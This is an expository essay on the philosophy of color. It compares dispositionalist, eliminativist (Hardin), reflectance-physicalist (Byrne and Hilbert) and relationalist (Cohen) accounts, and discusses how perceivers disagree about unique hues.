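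Johnston preferred to identify colors with dispositions rather than with the physical properties that cause our color experiences, because vision can acquaint us with dispositions and we value being acquainted with the colors. Byrne and Hilbert object that changing what we mean by "color" cannot satisfy that wish. Someone who longs for Lara's love, and then learns that Lara is fictional, does not get that love by giving the name "Lara" to Cara, who does love them. Byrne and Hilbert add that canaries, some taxis and legal pads visibly appear to share a property. They argue that this property is surely canary yellow if anything is, and that Johnston has not shown that it is a disposition. Johnston has since abandoned dispositionalism and now holds that colors are neither dispositions to affect us nor physical properties.

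### Who counts as a normal perceiver

The formula also needs a definition of normal perceivers. Suppose they are the people who pass the standard tests for color vision deficiency. Byrne and Hilbert (2017) argue that nothing then looks unique green to normal perceivers in general, because people who pass the tests differ so much in the greens they choose as unique green. The formula therefore implies that nothing is unique green, although some things are bluish green and others are yellowish green.

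The formula also leaves a gap between the bluish greens and the yellowish greens. A chip in this gap looks green to everyone, but bluish to some people and yellowish to others. According to the formula, the chip is green, but it is not bluish, yellowish, or free of both. A dispositionalist could accept this and say that only broad colors such as green are dispositions. Everyone who sees a chip as unique green would then be mistaken. Broad colors can raise the same problem, since some lights near the border between blue and green look blue to one normal observer and green to another.

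Requiring only that a thing look unique green to some normal perceivers does not help. The disputed chip looks unique green to one of the two people and yellowish green to the other, so it would have to be both, which is impossible.

A majority vote does not settle which wavelength is pure green. In Hurvich's experiment, no wavelength had a majority, and if the most popular choice wins anyway, 35 of the 50 people were wrong. The result also depends on which question people vote on. Suppose they vote separately on whether a light looks bluish and whether it looks yellowish. For a wavelength in the middle of people's choices, most would answer no to each question, so the light would count as pure green even if most people saw some blue or yellow in it.

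The chip's color also depends on whose perceptions count. If a plague killed most of the people who see the chip as pure green, the chip would become yellowish without any change in its surface. A dispositionalist can prevent this by fixing the group as the people alive today, but it is hard to see why the chip's color should depend on them rather than on people a century ago.

An average avoids some of these problems, since it exists even when no choice has a majority. But averages differ between populations and between methods of measurement, so we would still have to choose one. We can use the standard observer, a published table of average color-matching data, to predict which lights will match, but not which one will look pure green. People can agree to use an average for practical purposes, but that is no reason to think that people who differ from it see the chip's color wrongly.

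The remaining option is to define color relative to each individual perceiver. McGinn did something similar for groups in 1983. He imagined Martians who distinguish colors as finely as we do, but to whom the things that look red to us look green. He saw no way to choose between the two groups, and concluded that the same object is red with respect to us and green with respect to them. If we treat the two people looking at the chip in the same way, the chip is unique green with respect to one and yellowish green with respect to the other, and neither is mistaken.

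This removes the contradiction by denying that the chip has a color independently of any particular perceiver. The resulting view, relationalism, also makes color depend on the viewing circumstances, because one person's choice of unique green can change with the light.

McGinn thought this relativity followed from dispositionalism itself, but Byrne and Hilbert show it doesn't. If red is the disposition to look red to normal humans, it is a single property that a tomato has or lacks no matter who is looking. To get from dispositionalism to relationalism, we need the further premise that no choice of perceiver is better than the others. The failure of both the majority and the average as standards is evidence for this premise.

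### Locke on swapped colors

In a later chapter of the Essay, Locke imagines two people who differ much more than the two looking at the chip. A violet produces in one the idea that a marigold produces in the other, and vice versa. Locke says that nobody could discover this, because one person's mind cannot enter another's body to see what appears there. Both would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and both would tell the flowers apart equally well.

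Locke concludes that neither person's ideas are false. A simple idea is true if it corresponds to the power in the object that produces it, and both people's ideas do. The word "blue" properly stands for whatever it is in the violet that lets our eyes distinguish it from other things. Locke thinks that people's color ideas are mostly alike, but adds that proving otherwise would be of little use, so we need not pursue the question.

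The violet is blue for both people, though their ideas differ, because "blue" stands for the same thing in the flower. This is therefore not relationalism about the word. McGinn's Martians are different because they call green the things we call red.

The two people looking at the chip are more like us and the Martians. If we ask them for a green with no yellow in it, they hand us different chips, so their difference can be detected, unlike the one Locke imagined. Locke's account still makes both of their ideas true, since each corresponds to a power that the chip has. Locke does allow that people can misapply a name by using it for a different idea than others do. But if both people mean the same thing by "pure green", and each applies it to a chip that looks that way to them, this test does not show that either of them is wrong.

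## Hardin's account: nothing has the colors we see

Locke holds that both people looking at the chip have true ideas, because each idea corresponds to a power in the chip. The philosopher C. L. Hardin thinks neither sees a color the chip has, because no physical object has a color. Hardin's *Color for Philosophers* (1988, expanded in 1993) made this eliminativist view hard to ignore, partly because it drew heavily on the science of color vision. Scientists may find the view less strange than philosophers do. Byrne and Hilbert reject it in *Color realism and color science* (2003), but they suspect it is the most popular opinion among people who study color professionally.

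*Are ‘Scientific’ Objects Coloured?* (Hardin, 1984) concludes that colors cannot be physical properties outside us, so anyone who wants to go on calling things colored must treat colors as dispositions to affect perceivers, "warts and all". Perceiver variation was one of the warts. The essay mentions in passing that some "hair-shirt physicalists" might say that ordinary statements about color are simply false. Four years later, Hardin had adopted that view.

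### The argument from structure

Suppose an experimenter asks a woman to use a monochromator, a device that selects light of a single wavelength, to find a green that is neither yellow nor blue. She settles on about 503 nanometers. The experimenter then asks for an orange that is neither red nor yellow. She can find an orange with as much red in it as yellow, but she has no idea what an orange with neither would be. Hardin concludes that the difference between unique hues, like that green, and mixed hues, like orange, is part of what colors are. The opposition between red and green is also part of what colors are. If there were reddish greens, we could move from red to green by small steps of similarity without passing through yellow or blue, and the hues would no longer form a single circle.

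Hardin argues that if colors are some physical property, that property must have a structure that matches theirs, and wavelength does not. Most people see light of 503 nanometers as pure green, but a mixture of 490 and 540 nanometers can look the same, so a physical mixture can have a simple hue. Light of a single wavelength can also have a mixed hue, such as orange. Wavelengths also don't exclude each other as red and green do. A surface can reflect equal amounts of greenish light at 503 nanometers and reddish light at 650, and it will look white or gray with a trace of yellow.

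Hardin finds nothing that blue objects have in common except the light they send to the eye. The sky is blue because air scatters sunlight, sapphire because electrons pass from iron to titanium, and some birds because light interferes between layers of their feathers. A physicalist can instead group together all surfaces whose reflectances affect our cones alike. Hardin (1998), in *Philosophy and Color*, accepts that this accounts for metameric matches, but objects that it makes no sense to call one reflectance elementary and another mixed. In Hardin's view, reflectances help cause our experiences of color but are not colors themselves.

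The nervous system seemed a more likely place to find the structure. In 1984 Hardin described a neural code in which unique yellow occurs when the red–green signal is at its resting level and the yellow–blue signal is strongly positive. But the opponent cells in the retina turned out not to match the unique hues, which weakens this part of his case. His negative claim, that reflectances lack the division between pure and mixed hues, does not depend on finding that division in the brain.

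The claim that the division is essential to color is weaker. People are no more consistent about unique hues than about mixed ones. Hardin could answer that the argument concerns what the experimenter's request means, not how consistently people carry it out. But most inexperienced observers did not pick out exactly four papers as having a unique hue, so the distinction may be less obvious to most people than the woman at the monochromator makes it seem.

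The argument does not need a claim as strong as Johnston's Revelation. It requires only that orange is a mixture, as it appears to be, even if experience doesn't reveal most of a color's nature. Byrne and Hilbert accept that orange is a mixture, but think a physicalist can explain this by appealing to the properties that color experience represents surfaces as having.

### Two colleagues and a set of chips

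Hardin's argument from variation uses Munsell chips that range from blue-green to green. You look at the randomly spread chips one at a time, on a dark gray background in north daylight. You choose one as unique green, and your colleague chooses another. In the passage that Byrne and Hilbert quote, Hardin says that if the question of which chip is unique green has an answer at all, "it can be answered only by convention". We could decree that the most frequently chosen chip is unique green, but we could also decree something else.

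It is hard to say which normal perceiver should count, and Hardin thinks the normal conditions are just as hard to specify. Sunlight is good for looking at chips but useless for looking at stars or glowing fish. The background matters too. In *Three Concepts of Color*, Hardin describes a chip that is yellow in one setting and brown in another, and concludes that its color depends on "the company that it keeps". No single background brings out every color, since browns and blacks need surroundings that other colors don't. In a commentary printed with Byrne and Hilbert's article, Hardin adds that color technologists have never worked out which background shows a chip's true color, and choose one to suit the job.

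Even if Hardin is right that no perceiver and no conditions are privileged, it doesn't follow that nothing is colored. Hansen sets out an argument from nearly the same premises, that perceivers disagree widely and that there is no good reason to favor one normal observer, to the conclusion that colors involve a relation to perceivers. In *Colour variation without objective colour* (2022), Brown accepts that relationalists and eliminativists share this starting point. Relationalists then count nearly all color experiences as veridical, while eliminativists count none.

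Brown sides with the eliminativists. The chip causes one colleague to see pure green and the other to see a yellowish green. Brown argues that if this is enough to make both experiences veridical, calling an experience veridical adds almost nothing to saying that the chip caused it. This is a serious challenge to relationalists, who need to explain how someone could see a chip and get its color wrong. It doesn't challenge someone who thinks only one colleague is right, because Brown assumes from the outset that this view has failed.

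### What a convention can settle

Byrne and Hilbert find Hardin's appeal to convention odd. Whether a chip looks unique green to you depends on the chip and your visual system, which no decree can change, and whether it is as it looks depends on the chip. They think Hardin has confused this last question with the question of how to use the words "unique green". Even if nothing is colored, it would be impractical to stop using color words, so we have to decide on a rule for applying them. But Hardin asked which chip is unique green, and on Hardin's own view the answer should have been that neither is.

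They seem right about this, and the correction makes Hardin's position clearer. An eliminativist can recommend a convention for using color words, but must not offer it as the answer to a question about the chip. Hardin's later writing is more cautious. In the last of the essays in Munsell Color's *Three Concepts of Color*, Hardin suggests that there may be "no meaningful answer" to the question of whose eyes show the true colors of things. This differs from eliminativism, since an eliminativist would answer that nobody's eyes do.

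Byrne and Hilbert take the correction seriously because it seems to lead to the conclusion that nothing has any color. If anything is unique green, presumably one of these chips is. So if neither colleague's chip is unique green, and no other candidate is either, nothing is. It is then hard to see why anything would have any other exact shade. Byrne and Hilbert avoid this conclusion by rejecting the first step, that neither colleague's chip is unique green. One of the colleagues may be right, even if nobody can ever know which.

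Hardin compares such unknowable facts to the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. When the Michelson–Morley experiment failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, physicists gave up the ether rather than call the motion unknowable. In *Color realism redux*, Byrne and Hilbert (2003) reply that the ether theory, together with some plausible assumptions, made a prediction that failed. They say that their own theory predicts that some things are unique green, and that no experiment has shown this to be false. That is true, but partly because nobody knows what such an experiment would look like.

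They also give a positive reason to believe in a unique green chip. Suppose we arrange the chips in a row, from those that everyone calls bluish green to those that everyone calls yellowish green, so that they get steadily less bluish and more yellowish. The smaller the steps, the more likely it is that some chip is neither bluish nor yellowish. We can therefore have good reason to think that there is a unique green chip without being able to identify it. This argument assumes that the chips at the ends really are bluish green and yellowish green. An eliminativist rejects that assumption and says only that they look that way.

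### From disputed shades to no colors

The colleagues disagree about which chip is pure green, but they agree that both chips and grass are green. Hardin's explanation is that ordinary color words are "crude", so small differences between people's eyes rarely affect whether a word applies.

A dispute about exact shades could count against the greenness of grass if it showed that grass has no exact shade. Anything green must be some particular shade of green, just as anything tall must have some particular height, so grass with no exact shade would not be green. But disagreement does not show that grass has no exact shade. Two surveyors with poor instruments may disagree about a hill's height even though it has one.

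Disagreement does show that if there are true exact shades, most people get them wrong. *Locating the Unique Hues* discusses a study of spectral lights in which the average choice of unique green was 509 nanometers, with individual choices ranging from 21 nanometers below the average to 27 above. It estimates that even if the average is correct, around 90% of normal observers misperceive unique green. Most of this error consists in seeing a green thing as a slightly wrong green. The error extends to the broad colors only near a border, as when one person's pure green is another's pure blue, and for most people grass is far from that border.

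The argument from variation alone does not support the conclusion that nothing is colored. It also needs the premise that a shade nobody can identify does not exist, and Byrne and Hilbert reject that premise.

Wide agreement does not prove that grass is green. People with similar eyes would agree about grass whether or not it had a color. Hardin points out that daily experience also leads us to believe, wrongly, that rocks are solid all the way through and that the heavens turn every 24 hours. The argument from structure is a greater threat to the claim that grass is green, because it does not rely on disagreement. If no property of grass could be a hue, grass would not be green even if everyone agreed that it was. Anyone who thinks that physicalists can explain the difference between pure and mixed hues has much less reason to be an eliminativist.

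### Talking about colors that nothing has

Eliminativists must still explain why we manage so well with color words that, taken literally, are never true of anything. Some of them locate colors in sensations or the brain. Byrne and Hilbert think this makes the view worse, since nothing in the brain has the right colors. They suggest that the most defensible version treats colors as most of us treat witches, which don't exist even in the minds of people who believe in them.

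Unlike talk of witches, though, color talk is useful. A cook who sends back green tomatoes is usually right that they are unripe. On the eliminativist view the tomatoes have no color, but they reliably look a certain way to the cook, and that look goes with being unripe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the error of taking objects to be colored to mirror illusions, which are useful because they are systematic. Some philosophers therefore recommend fictionalism, on which "the tomatoes are green" keeps its ordinary meaning and we treat the sentence as if it were true. Brown lists other benefits of color vision that don't depend on objects having colors, such as tracking an object as it moves and recognizing what it is made of.

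In the later essays, Hardin calls the colors we experience natural signs of patterns of light. A sign can be reliable without resembling what it stands for, as smoke is a reliable sign of fire. Our ancestors needed color vision only to find ripe fruit among leaves and spot predators in dappled shade, and they gained no special advantage from agreeing exactly about colors. That would explain why people agree about the color of fruit but disagree about color chips.

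Byrne and Hilbert object that it is mysterious why evolution would equip so many animals to represent properties that nothing has. Hardin's account of signs explains why color vision is useful, but does not fully explain why color vision presents surfaces as having colors. Byrne and Hilbert also warn that similar arguments would remove sounds and smells from the world. An eliminativist could accept that, but the view becomes harder to accept with each sense it covers. The philosopher Arstila, who tries to make eliminativism more plausible, admits that people rarely defend it, because it is hard to see colorful objects and not believe in their colors.

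### Standards that are chosen for a purpose

Hardin's convention cannot tell us which chip is unique green, but it can settle practical disputes. Suppose a paint maker and a customer agree in their contract that one particular chip will count as "pure green". If the maker delivers paint that is visibly yellower than the chip, the customer can refuse it, even if it looks pure green to the factory manager. The customer may see a little blue in the chip, but that doesn't affect whether the batch meets the contract either.

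The chosen chip can still be a bad standard, because it may fade or most buyers may find it too blue. These are reasons to change the standard, and they depend on what the paint is for. They are not evidence that the old chip was never really green, or that people who liked it had faulty eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we could fix one reflectance as green, but only in a highly arbitrary way. This arbitrariness is a fair objection to a standard that is supposed to reveal the true color of things, but it matters much less if the standard is only used for ordering paint.

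A standard may also serve one purpose but not another. Hardin points out, for example, that the standard observer predicts color matches but not pure hues.

In his later essay, Hardin compares the study of color to the design of a multipurpose auditorium. The room has to serve lectures, string quartets, operas, rock concerts and perhaps films, and many of their requirements conflict. The designer must understand the physics of sound, but also how people hear and what they enjoy. Hardin recommends studying color from a similar plurality of viewpoints, resting on common principles. We can take the comparison further than Hardin does. A designer can't determine the correct echo by measurement without knowing what the room is for. Once the owner decides to use it mainly for lectures, the designer can measure whether an echo is too long. A string quartet may still dislike the result without having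 misheard anything.

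## Byrne and Hilbert's account: colors as types of reflectance

As reflectance physicalists, Byrne and Hilbert hold that the disputed chip's exact color is a physical property of its surface. They therefore need a physical property with the structure Hardin described and an explanation of why so many people with good eyesight misperceive the chip's color.

### Why a color is a type of reflectance

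Byrne and Hilbert arrive at reflectance by elimination. When someone looks at a tomato, the tomato itself looks red, so the color should be a property of its surface. The color should also stay the same when the lighting changes, because a tomato doesn't seem to change color when it is carried from a sunny garden into a kitchen lit by bulbs. That rules out the mixture of wavelengths reaching the eye, which changes with the lighting. Reflectance stays the same under both lights, and vision scientists have worked out ways a visual system could estimate it from the cones' responses.

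In a commentary printed with the article, the computer scientist Brian Funt objects that colors are only roughly constant. In a laboratory booth, a tomato looks a noticeably different red when the light changes from daylight to a tungsten bulb. Byrne and Hilbert reply that they never meant to claim perfect constancy. They hold that the visual system estimates reflectance, often somewhat inaccurately.

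A single reflectance curve is too specific to be a color, however. Byrne and Hilbert show the curves of four objects that reflect very different proportions of light at each wavelength, yet match for the standard observer under one standard light. All four appear to have the same exact shade, and there is no reason to identify that shade with one curve rather than another. Broad colors raise the same problem even without such matches, since two purple things usually have different reflectances. Byrne and Hilbert therefore identify each color with a type of reflectance, which is a set of curves. Purple is a large set, and an exact shade of purple is a smaller set within it. The four objects have the same exact shade because their curves belong to the same small set.

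Physicists would have no use for these sets, because the curves in each have little in common except their effect on eyes like ours. Byrne and Hilbert admit this but deny that it makes colors subjective. Rubies would have had the same type of reflectance even if humans had never evolved color vision, although fire engines would not have been red. Similarly, the standard observer comes from human color matches, but the numbers it assigns to a ruby's reflectance under a given light do not depend on whether humans exist.

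Michael Brill, another commentator, points out that surfaces that match under one lamp may differ under another, so it is unclear which matches should define the sets. A set of every surface that could match a given one under at least one light would be far too large to be a single color. Funt suggests choosing one standard light, such as an imaginary one with equal energy at every wavelength. Byrne and Hilbert welcome this as a clear way to describe the sets, but admit they cannot say exactly which set each color experience represents.

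The philosopher Martin Hahn imagines a car maker that sells two paints, Mundane Blue and Metameric Blue. They look the same in daylight, but at sunset Metameric Blue takes on a silvery tint. Buyers would surely count these as two colors, and Hahn concludes that every difference in reflectance is a difference in color. Byrne and Hilbert think Hahn's conclusion is compatible with their view, because surfaces can have more specific colors than human vision represents. A surface then has many colors at once, as a scarf can be both red and scarlet, but it can't have two that exclude each other, such as pure green and yellowish green.

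Traffic lights emit light and stained glass transmits it, so reflectance alone can't account for their colors. Byrne and Hilbert therefore widen reflectance to productance, the ratio of the light a thing reflects, transmits or emits to the light that falls on it. Suppose that at some wavelength a lamp reflects a fifth of the light that falls on it and also emits 30 units of its own. If 100 units fall on it, it sends out 50, and its productance is 0.5. If only 50 fall on it, it sends out 40, and its productance is 0.8. Zoltán Jakab and Brian McLaughlin object that a firefly glowing in total darkness would have no definite productance, since we would have to divide by zero. Byrne and Hilbert answer that a productance is relative to a possible light, not to the actual one, so even in the dark the firefly has a definite productance for each level of light that could fall on it.

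### Four hue magnitudes

Hardin objected that no reflectance is a mixture of others the way orange is a mixture of red and yellow. Byrne and Hilbert begin their answer by noting that people say one chip has more blue in it than another, or that a light is 40 percent red and 60 percent yellow, and that they give similar estimates for the same light. This is puzzling if red is simply a property, because a thing either has a property or lacks it. Byrne and Hilbert conclude that color experience represents things as having proportions of four quantities, the hue magnitudes R, Y, G and B.

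They compare this with describing a rectangle by its height as a percentage of its "size", meaning its height plus its width. If one rectangle's height is 25 percent of its size and another's is 20 percent, we can work out that the second is skinnier. We couldn't do that if we knew only that the shapes were called "Alf" and "Bert". Similarly, an experience that represents a tangerine as having R and Y in roughly equal proportions carries information about which other things the tangerine resembles in color.

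Orange is then a mixture because anything that looks orange looks to have both R and Y. Green is not a mixture, because a thing can look green while looking to have only G. Purple is more like blue than like green because purple things and blue things all look to have some B, while many green things don't.

So far this describes only experience. If colors are physical, the four magnitudes must be physical too, and Byrne and Hilbert sketch how they could be. Imagine that light with equal energy at every wavelength falls on a surface. Let L, M and S be the degrees to which the reflected light would stimulate the three types of cone. The sketch then has four conditions:

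- The surface has some R if L is greater than M.
- It has some G if M is greater than L.
- It has some Y if L + M is greater than S.
- It has some B if S is greater than L + M.

The greater the difference, the higher the value. The simplest numerical version sets each value equal to the difference. Suppose L = 50, M = 30 and S = 75. L exceeds M by 20, so R is 20 and G is zero. L + M is 80, which exceeds S by 5, so Y is 5 and B is zero. The total is 25, so the surface is 80 percent red and 20 percent yellow, the proportions Byrne and Hilbert use to describe how a tomato looks. If S were 80 instead, the surface would be pure red, and if S were 85, it would be a slightly bluish red.

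This model has much of the structure that Hardin asked for. Nothing can be both reddish and greenish, because L can't be both greater and less than M. A surface that reflects many wavelengths can still have a pure hue, because hue depends only on the three totals.

But the conditions compare L, M and S directly, so the three need a common scale. If we measured S in units half as large, the surface's S value would be 150 instead of 75. The surface would then have 70 of B and 20 of R, and we would have to call it a reddish blue. We can compare a rectangle's height and width because both are lengths, but the physics of light doesn't determine how much stimulation of the S cones equals a given amount for the L cones. The obvious way to set the scale is to ask people which surfaces look pure, but people disagree about that.

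The sketch also makes false predictions. Jakab and McLaughlin report that on standard estimates, surfaces that look pure red stimulate the S cones much less than the L and M cones together, although the model requires the two to be equal. The same is true of many purplish surfaces, which the model would class as yellowish. Byrne and Hilbert reply that the conditions were "not any kind of definition", only a simple model meant to show that hue magnitudes could be physical. This reply protects the theory from the counterexamples but weakens the answer to Hardin, because Byrne and Hilbert have described a possible structure of pure and mixed hues without identifying the one that colors actually have.

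### Whose cones fix the values

The numbers 50, 30 and 75 in the example must come from a particular person's cones. Suppose the same light stimulates a second person's S cones slightly more, so that S is 80. The surface is then a yellowish red according to the first person's cones but pure red according to the second's. Nothing about the surface determines whose cones to use. Even choosing one person's cones may not be enough to settle the color, because, as Hardin points out, the balance between a person's opponent processes shifts with the brightness and size of a patch and with what the eye has adapted to.

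In their commentary, Scott Huettel, Thomas Polger and Michael Riley compare the set of red things to the set of things between two and three feet from them. A chair in that set exists independently of them, but whether it belongs to the set depends on where they are. Likewise, they argue, which reflectances count as red depends on what certain observers can tell apart.

We can avoid this dependence on perceivers by calculating L, M and S from one published table of cone sensitivities. Which surfaces are pure red then wouldn't change even if human eyes did, just as the set of things between two and three feet from a particular spot on the floor stays the same when everyone leaves the room. But we would still have to choose a table, and with a different table, different surfaces would be pure red.

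Byrne and Hilbert identify hue magnitudes with certain types of reflectance, which surfaces have whether or not anything has cones. In their 2017 article, they add that physicalists have no more reason to mention normal perceivers in saying what a color is than in saying what length is. They also warn against confusing a color with the conditions for seeing it. A thermostat detects that a room is below 65 degrees only if someone has set its dial correctly, but the temperature doesn't depend on the dial. Likewise, a chip looks brown only next to something lighter, but it doesn't follow that being brown is a relation between the chip and its surroundings.

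This account keeps colors independent of perceivers, but it leaves open which of the many types of reflectance is pure red. Byrne and Hilbert hold that pure red is whichever type our experiences of pure red represent, and they concede that no existing theory of representation is developed enough to identify that type. Human vision therefore helps determine which property we mean by "red", but not whether a tomato has that property.

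Byrne and Hilbert's view of animal vision raises a further difficulty. They think that goldfish and humans see the same objects as having different colors and that both can be right, because their visual systems represent different types of reflectance. The two people looking at the chip might differ in the same way. If each person's experience of pure green represented the type of reflectance that usually causes it in that person, both would see the chip correctly. Byrne and Hilbert assume instead that both people attribute colors from a single family, in which pure green excludes yellowish green. That assumption is natural for two people with such similar eyes, but they would need a theory of representation to justify it.

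### Widespread error about exact shades

Byrne and Hilbert accept that many people misperceive exact shades. They don't find this very surprising, since people still see green things as green and orange things as orange.

Byrne and Hilbert argue that we should expect such errors. They imagine an animal whose senses detect a range of physical properties, some of them very similar. The animal gets incomplete information, so it sometimes mistakes one property for a similar one, and individuals differ in which mistakes they make. The mistakes persist because they rarely matter for survival. Most real animals are probably like this in some respects. But we know what counts as a mistake in this example because Byrne and Hilbert stipulate which properties the animal's senses detect, and with color that is part of what is in dispute.

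They also give a real example of widespread error, in judging the tilt of surfaces. An estimated 3 to 5 percent of people have aniseikonia, in which the two eyes receive images of different sizes or shapes, often because the person wears glasses with lenses of unequal power. The condition distorts judgments of distance that depend on comparing the two images, so people who have it can't see correctly whether a wall faces them squarely or is turned slightly to one side. Since many other defects of spatial vision are also common, Byrne and Hilbert conclude that people rarely see exactly the spatial properties that things have, yet nobody infers from these errors that walls have no orientation.

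Byrne and Hilbert admit, however, that we have no independent test for color like the tape measure a carpenter can use to check the wall. Only sight detects color, no theory lets us determine what color experiences represent, and colors play little part in any science except those that study animal behavior. The shape of a key, by contrast, affects which locks it opens as well as how it looks. Jonathan Cohen, a philosopher who defends relationalism, doubts that another sense for color would necessarily help, since it might support both people or neither.

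Without a test, we have no good reason to believe that any particular chip is unique green. Byrne and Hilbert say we may still have reason to believe that some chip is, just as detectives shouldn't doubt that someone murdered Professor Plum merely because no suspect is clearly the culprit.

Cohen objects that we believe in Plum's murderer because of what we already know. We know that somebody must have put the knife in the professor's back, and we understand how a murderer could leave too little evidence for a conviction. Cohen thinks we have no comparable knowledge about color. Byrne and Hilbert reply by appealing to their row of chips from bluish green to yellowish green, which gives a realist some reason to think that a unique green chip exists. The philosopher Edward Averill raises another difference, which the row of chips doesn't remove. We can describe evidence that would identify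 Plum's killer, such as fingerprints on the knife, so the comparison suggests that somebody could in principle find the unique green chip. Averill thinks Byrne and Hilbert need to explain how, and they don't.

Byrne and Hilbert accept instead that there may be unknowable color facts, such as the fact that a certain chip is unique green. Critics sometimes exaggerate how much would be unknowable. Byrne and Hilbert insist that we know that red cabbages are reddish purple, that peas are yellowish green and that lemons are close to unique yellow. At worst, we can't know that a particular lemon is exactly unique yellow.

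Byrne and Hilbert hold that seeing a tomato as red is ordinarily good evidence that it is red. Each person's evidence becomes much weaker when other people with normal vision see a different color, which happens with unique green but hardly ever with the red of tomatoes. Byrne and Hilbert don't think, however, that the majority decides what color things are.

Averill tests this position by imagining future humans whose M cones have become less sensitive to light between 540 and 600 nanometers. Gold jewelry looks yellow to us but red to them, and they agree among themselves as widely as we do. Byrne and Hilbert reply that we can know that gold is yellow without ruling out such remote possibilities, just as we can know other things without refuting every skeptic. This reply seems fair when the people are imaginary, but it helps less near the borders between broad colors, where actual people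 disagree. In 2017 Byrne and Hilbert accepted that two normal perceivers may never settle whether a greenish-bluish tie is blue or green, so some facts about broad colors may be unknowable too.

Some physicalists avoid attributing so much error to people. Jakab and McLaughlin suggest that one reflectance could be unique green for one type of perceiver and bluish green for another, much as a food can be digestible for one animal and not for another. Ned Block holds that two people's experiences of a surface can feel different while representing the same color, so neither need be wrong. Byrne and Hilbert reject both proposals. They think that two color experiences differ only if they represent different things, and that each color is a single property, the same for everyone. The conclusion that many people misperceive the chip depends on these two claims as well as on the claim that colors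 are reflectances.

### The exchange over "true blue"

The philosopher Michael Tye, also a physicalist, started a debate about such errors in the journal *Analysis* in 2006. In his example, a Munsell chip looks "true blue" (blue with no trace of another hue) to John and blue tinged with green to Jane. Both have passed the standard tests and are looking in good conditions. Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin report in *True Colors* that Tye concludes exactly one of them sees the chip as it is.

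Tye considers whether the other's visual system might not be working as evolution designed it to. He thinks this is possible but doubts it, because color vision evolved against many backgrounds and in many kinds of light, and objects don't always look exactly the same shade in all of them. He prefers to say that evolution gave us reliable detectors for broad colors such as blue, which were useful to our ancestors, but not for exact shades, which weren't. On this view, John and Jane both correctly see that the chip is blue. One of them is also right about the green tinge, but only by luck, and Tye writes that "we may very well never know" which hue chip 527 is.

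Cohen and his coauthors reply that normal observers also disagree about broad colors. In Malkoc and colleagues' color-naming data, seven samples were each called blue by at least one person, but 80 percent of people agreed on only two of them. Each of the seven was also called another color by at least one person. Cohen and his coauthors also cite color matching as evidence that such disagreement isn't only about words. If our eyes evolved to detect blue reliably, it is hard to see why normal observers would disagree about what is blue.

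Tye answered that people who disagree in this way may not be making errors. Suppose a surface looks orange to John and red to Jane. Tye takes orange to consist of being reddish and yellowish. If the surface is orange, Jane sees the reddishness correctly and merely misses the yellowishness, as someone might see that a bird is brown without noticing its spots. Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin (2007), in *The Truth about “The Truth about True Blue”*, reply that someone who fails to see yellowishness that is there doesn't reliably detect yellowishness or orange. But Tye's explanation required normal people to detect broad colors reliably.

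The reply succeeds against Tye's explanation, though someone could still say that normal people are reliable except near the borders. Tye's idea also fits poorly with hue magnitudes. If looking pure red means looking 100 percent R, then the experience of a person who sees an orange surface as pure red falsely represents the surface as having no Y, which is a bigger error than missing some of the yellow.

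Triplett (2007), in *Tye's Missing Shade of Blue*, argues that someone who believes in objective colors, as Tye does, should conclude that pure hues don't exist. That would remove the question of which chip is true blue, but it is hard to reconcile with Byrne and Hilbert's sketch of hue magnitudes. If a series of surfaces changes smoothly from greenish blue to reddish blue, M starts out greater than L and ends up smaller, so at some point the two must be equal, and a surface there would be pure blue. A set of printed chips could skip that point, so perhaps no chip is exactly pure blue, but a surface between two of them could be.

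In *Truest blue* (2007), Byrne and Hilbert saw no puzzle in the fact that normal people see the chip differently. They took it to show only that at most one of them sees it correctly. They also defended Tye against the data on broad colors. Tye can say that when two people disagree about whether something is blue, either one person's visual system or the viewing conditions depart from what evolution designed the system for. Cohen and colleagues point out that this relies on the explanation Tye had doubted, and they think Byrne and Hilbert left the main question unanswered. Saying that John sees the chip correctly if it is pure blue, and Jane does if it is greenish blue, doesn't explain what would make one of them right rather than the other.

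## Cohen's account: colors as relations to perceivers and circumstances

No one in the exchange over true blue could explain what would make John, rather than Jane, right about the chip's color. Cohen (2009) concludes in *The Red and the Real* that both are right. On his view, the chip is true blue for John in the circumstances in which he looks at it and greenish blue for Jane in hers, and it has no further color that one of them gets wrong.

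### Being a teacher and being poisonous

Cohen, in *Color Relationalism*, holds that things have colors through relations to perceivers and circumstances, much as someone is a teacher through a relation to students and not because of anything about their body. Being Alexander's teacher neither requires Aristotle to be Cleopatra's teacher too nor prevents it. Likewise, a chip that is pure green for one person may be the same color or a different one for someone else.

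The comparison with being a teacher has a limit, because anyone who teaches somebody is a teacher without qualification. If colors worked like that, a chip that was pure green for one person and yellowish green for another would be both pure green and yellowish green without qualification, and the contradiction would return. Being poisonous, an example from Byrne and Hilbert, is a better model. A shrub can be poisonous to a human and harmless to a deer, and there is no further question about whether it is really poisonous. Relationalists say the same about the chip's color. They can still agree that pure green and yellowish green exclude each other, because nothing can be both for the same perceiver in the same circumstances.

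### The argument from variation

The argument for this view can start with one person looking at two identical strips of colored paper, one on a yellowish background and the other on a greenish one. In Cohen's example, the first strip looks lighter and greener, and the second looks darker and yellower. Which background shows the color that both strips really have? Looking at a strip through a tube that hides its surroundings doesn't settle the question, because brown things look orange or yellow through such a tube. If the tube showed the true colors of things, nothing would be brown. Cohen adds that the strip's appearance would also vary with the material inside the tube.

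The same problem arises when two people with normal vision look at a light of 505 nanometers, and one sees a green with no blue or yellow in it while the other sees a bluish green. Applied to them, Cohen's argument has four steps:

1. The light looks different to the two people.
2. There is no independent reason to think that only one of them sees its color correctly.
3. It is therefore better to accept that both do than to choose one of them arbitrarily.
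4. The best way to accept both is to hold that colors are relations to perceivers and circumstances.

Step 1 is an experimental finding that Byrne and Hilbert don't dispute. Step 2 is a generalization from failed attempts to find such a reason, including the appeals to a majority and to an average made in defense of dispositionalism.

Step 3 relies on the principle that we should avoid arbitrary choices when we can, and it also requires ruling out the possibility that neither person is right. Cohen finds that possibility too skeptical. People will still differ even in the best viewing conditions, so if neither is right here, it is hard to see how anyone ever sees a color correctly. This objection expresses a preference for keeping the ordinary belief that things are colored unless we are forced to give it up. It doesn't refute eliminativism, because Hardin would accept that no one ever sees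 a color correctly.

Step 4 is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation could overturn it. Hansen, in *A New Argument from Interpersonal Variation to Subjectivism about Color*, calls the disagreement among normal observers "apparent". The qualifier is needed because, if relationalism is true, two people who see different colors in the light need not contradict each other.

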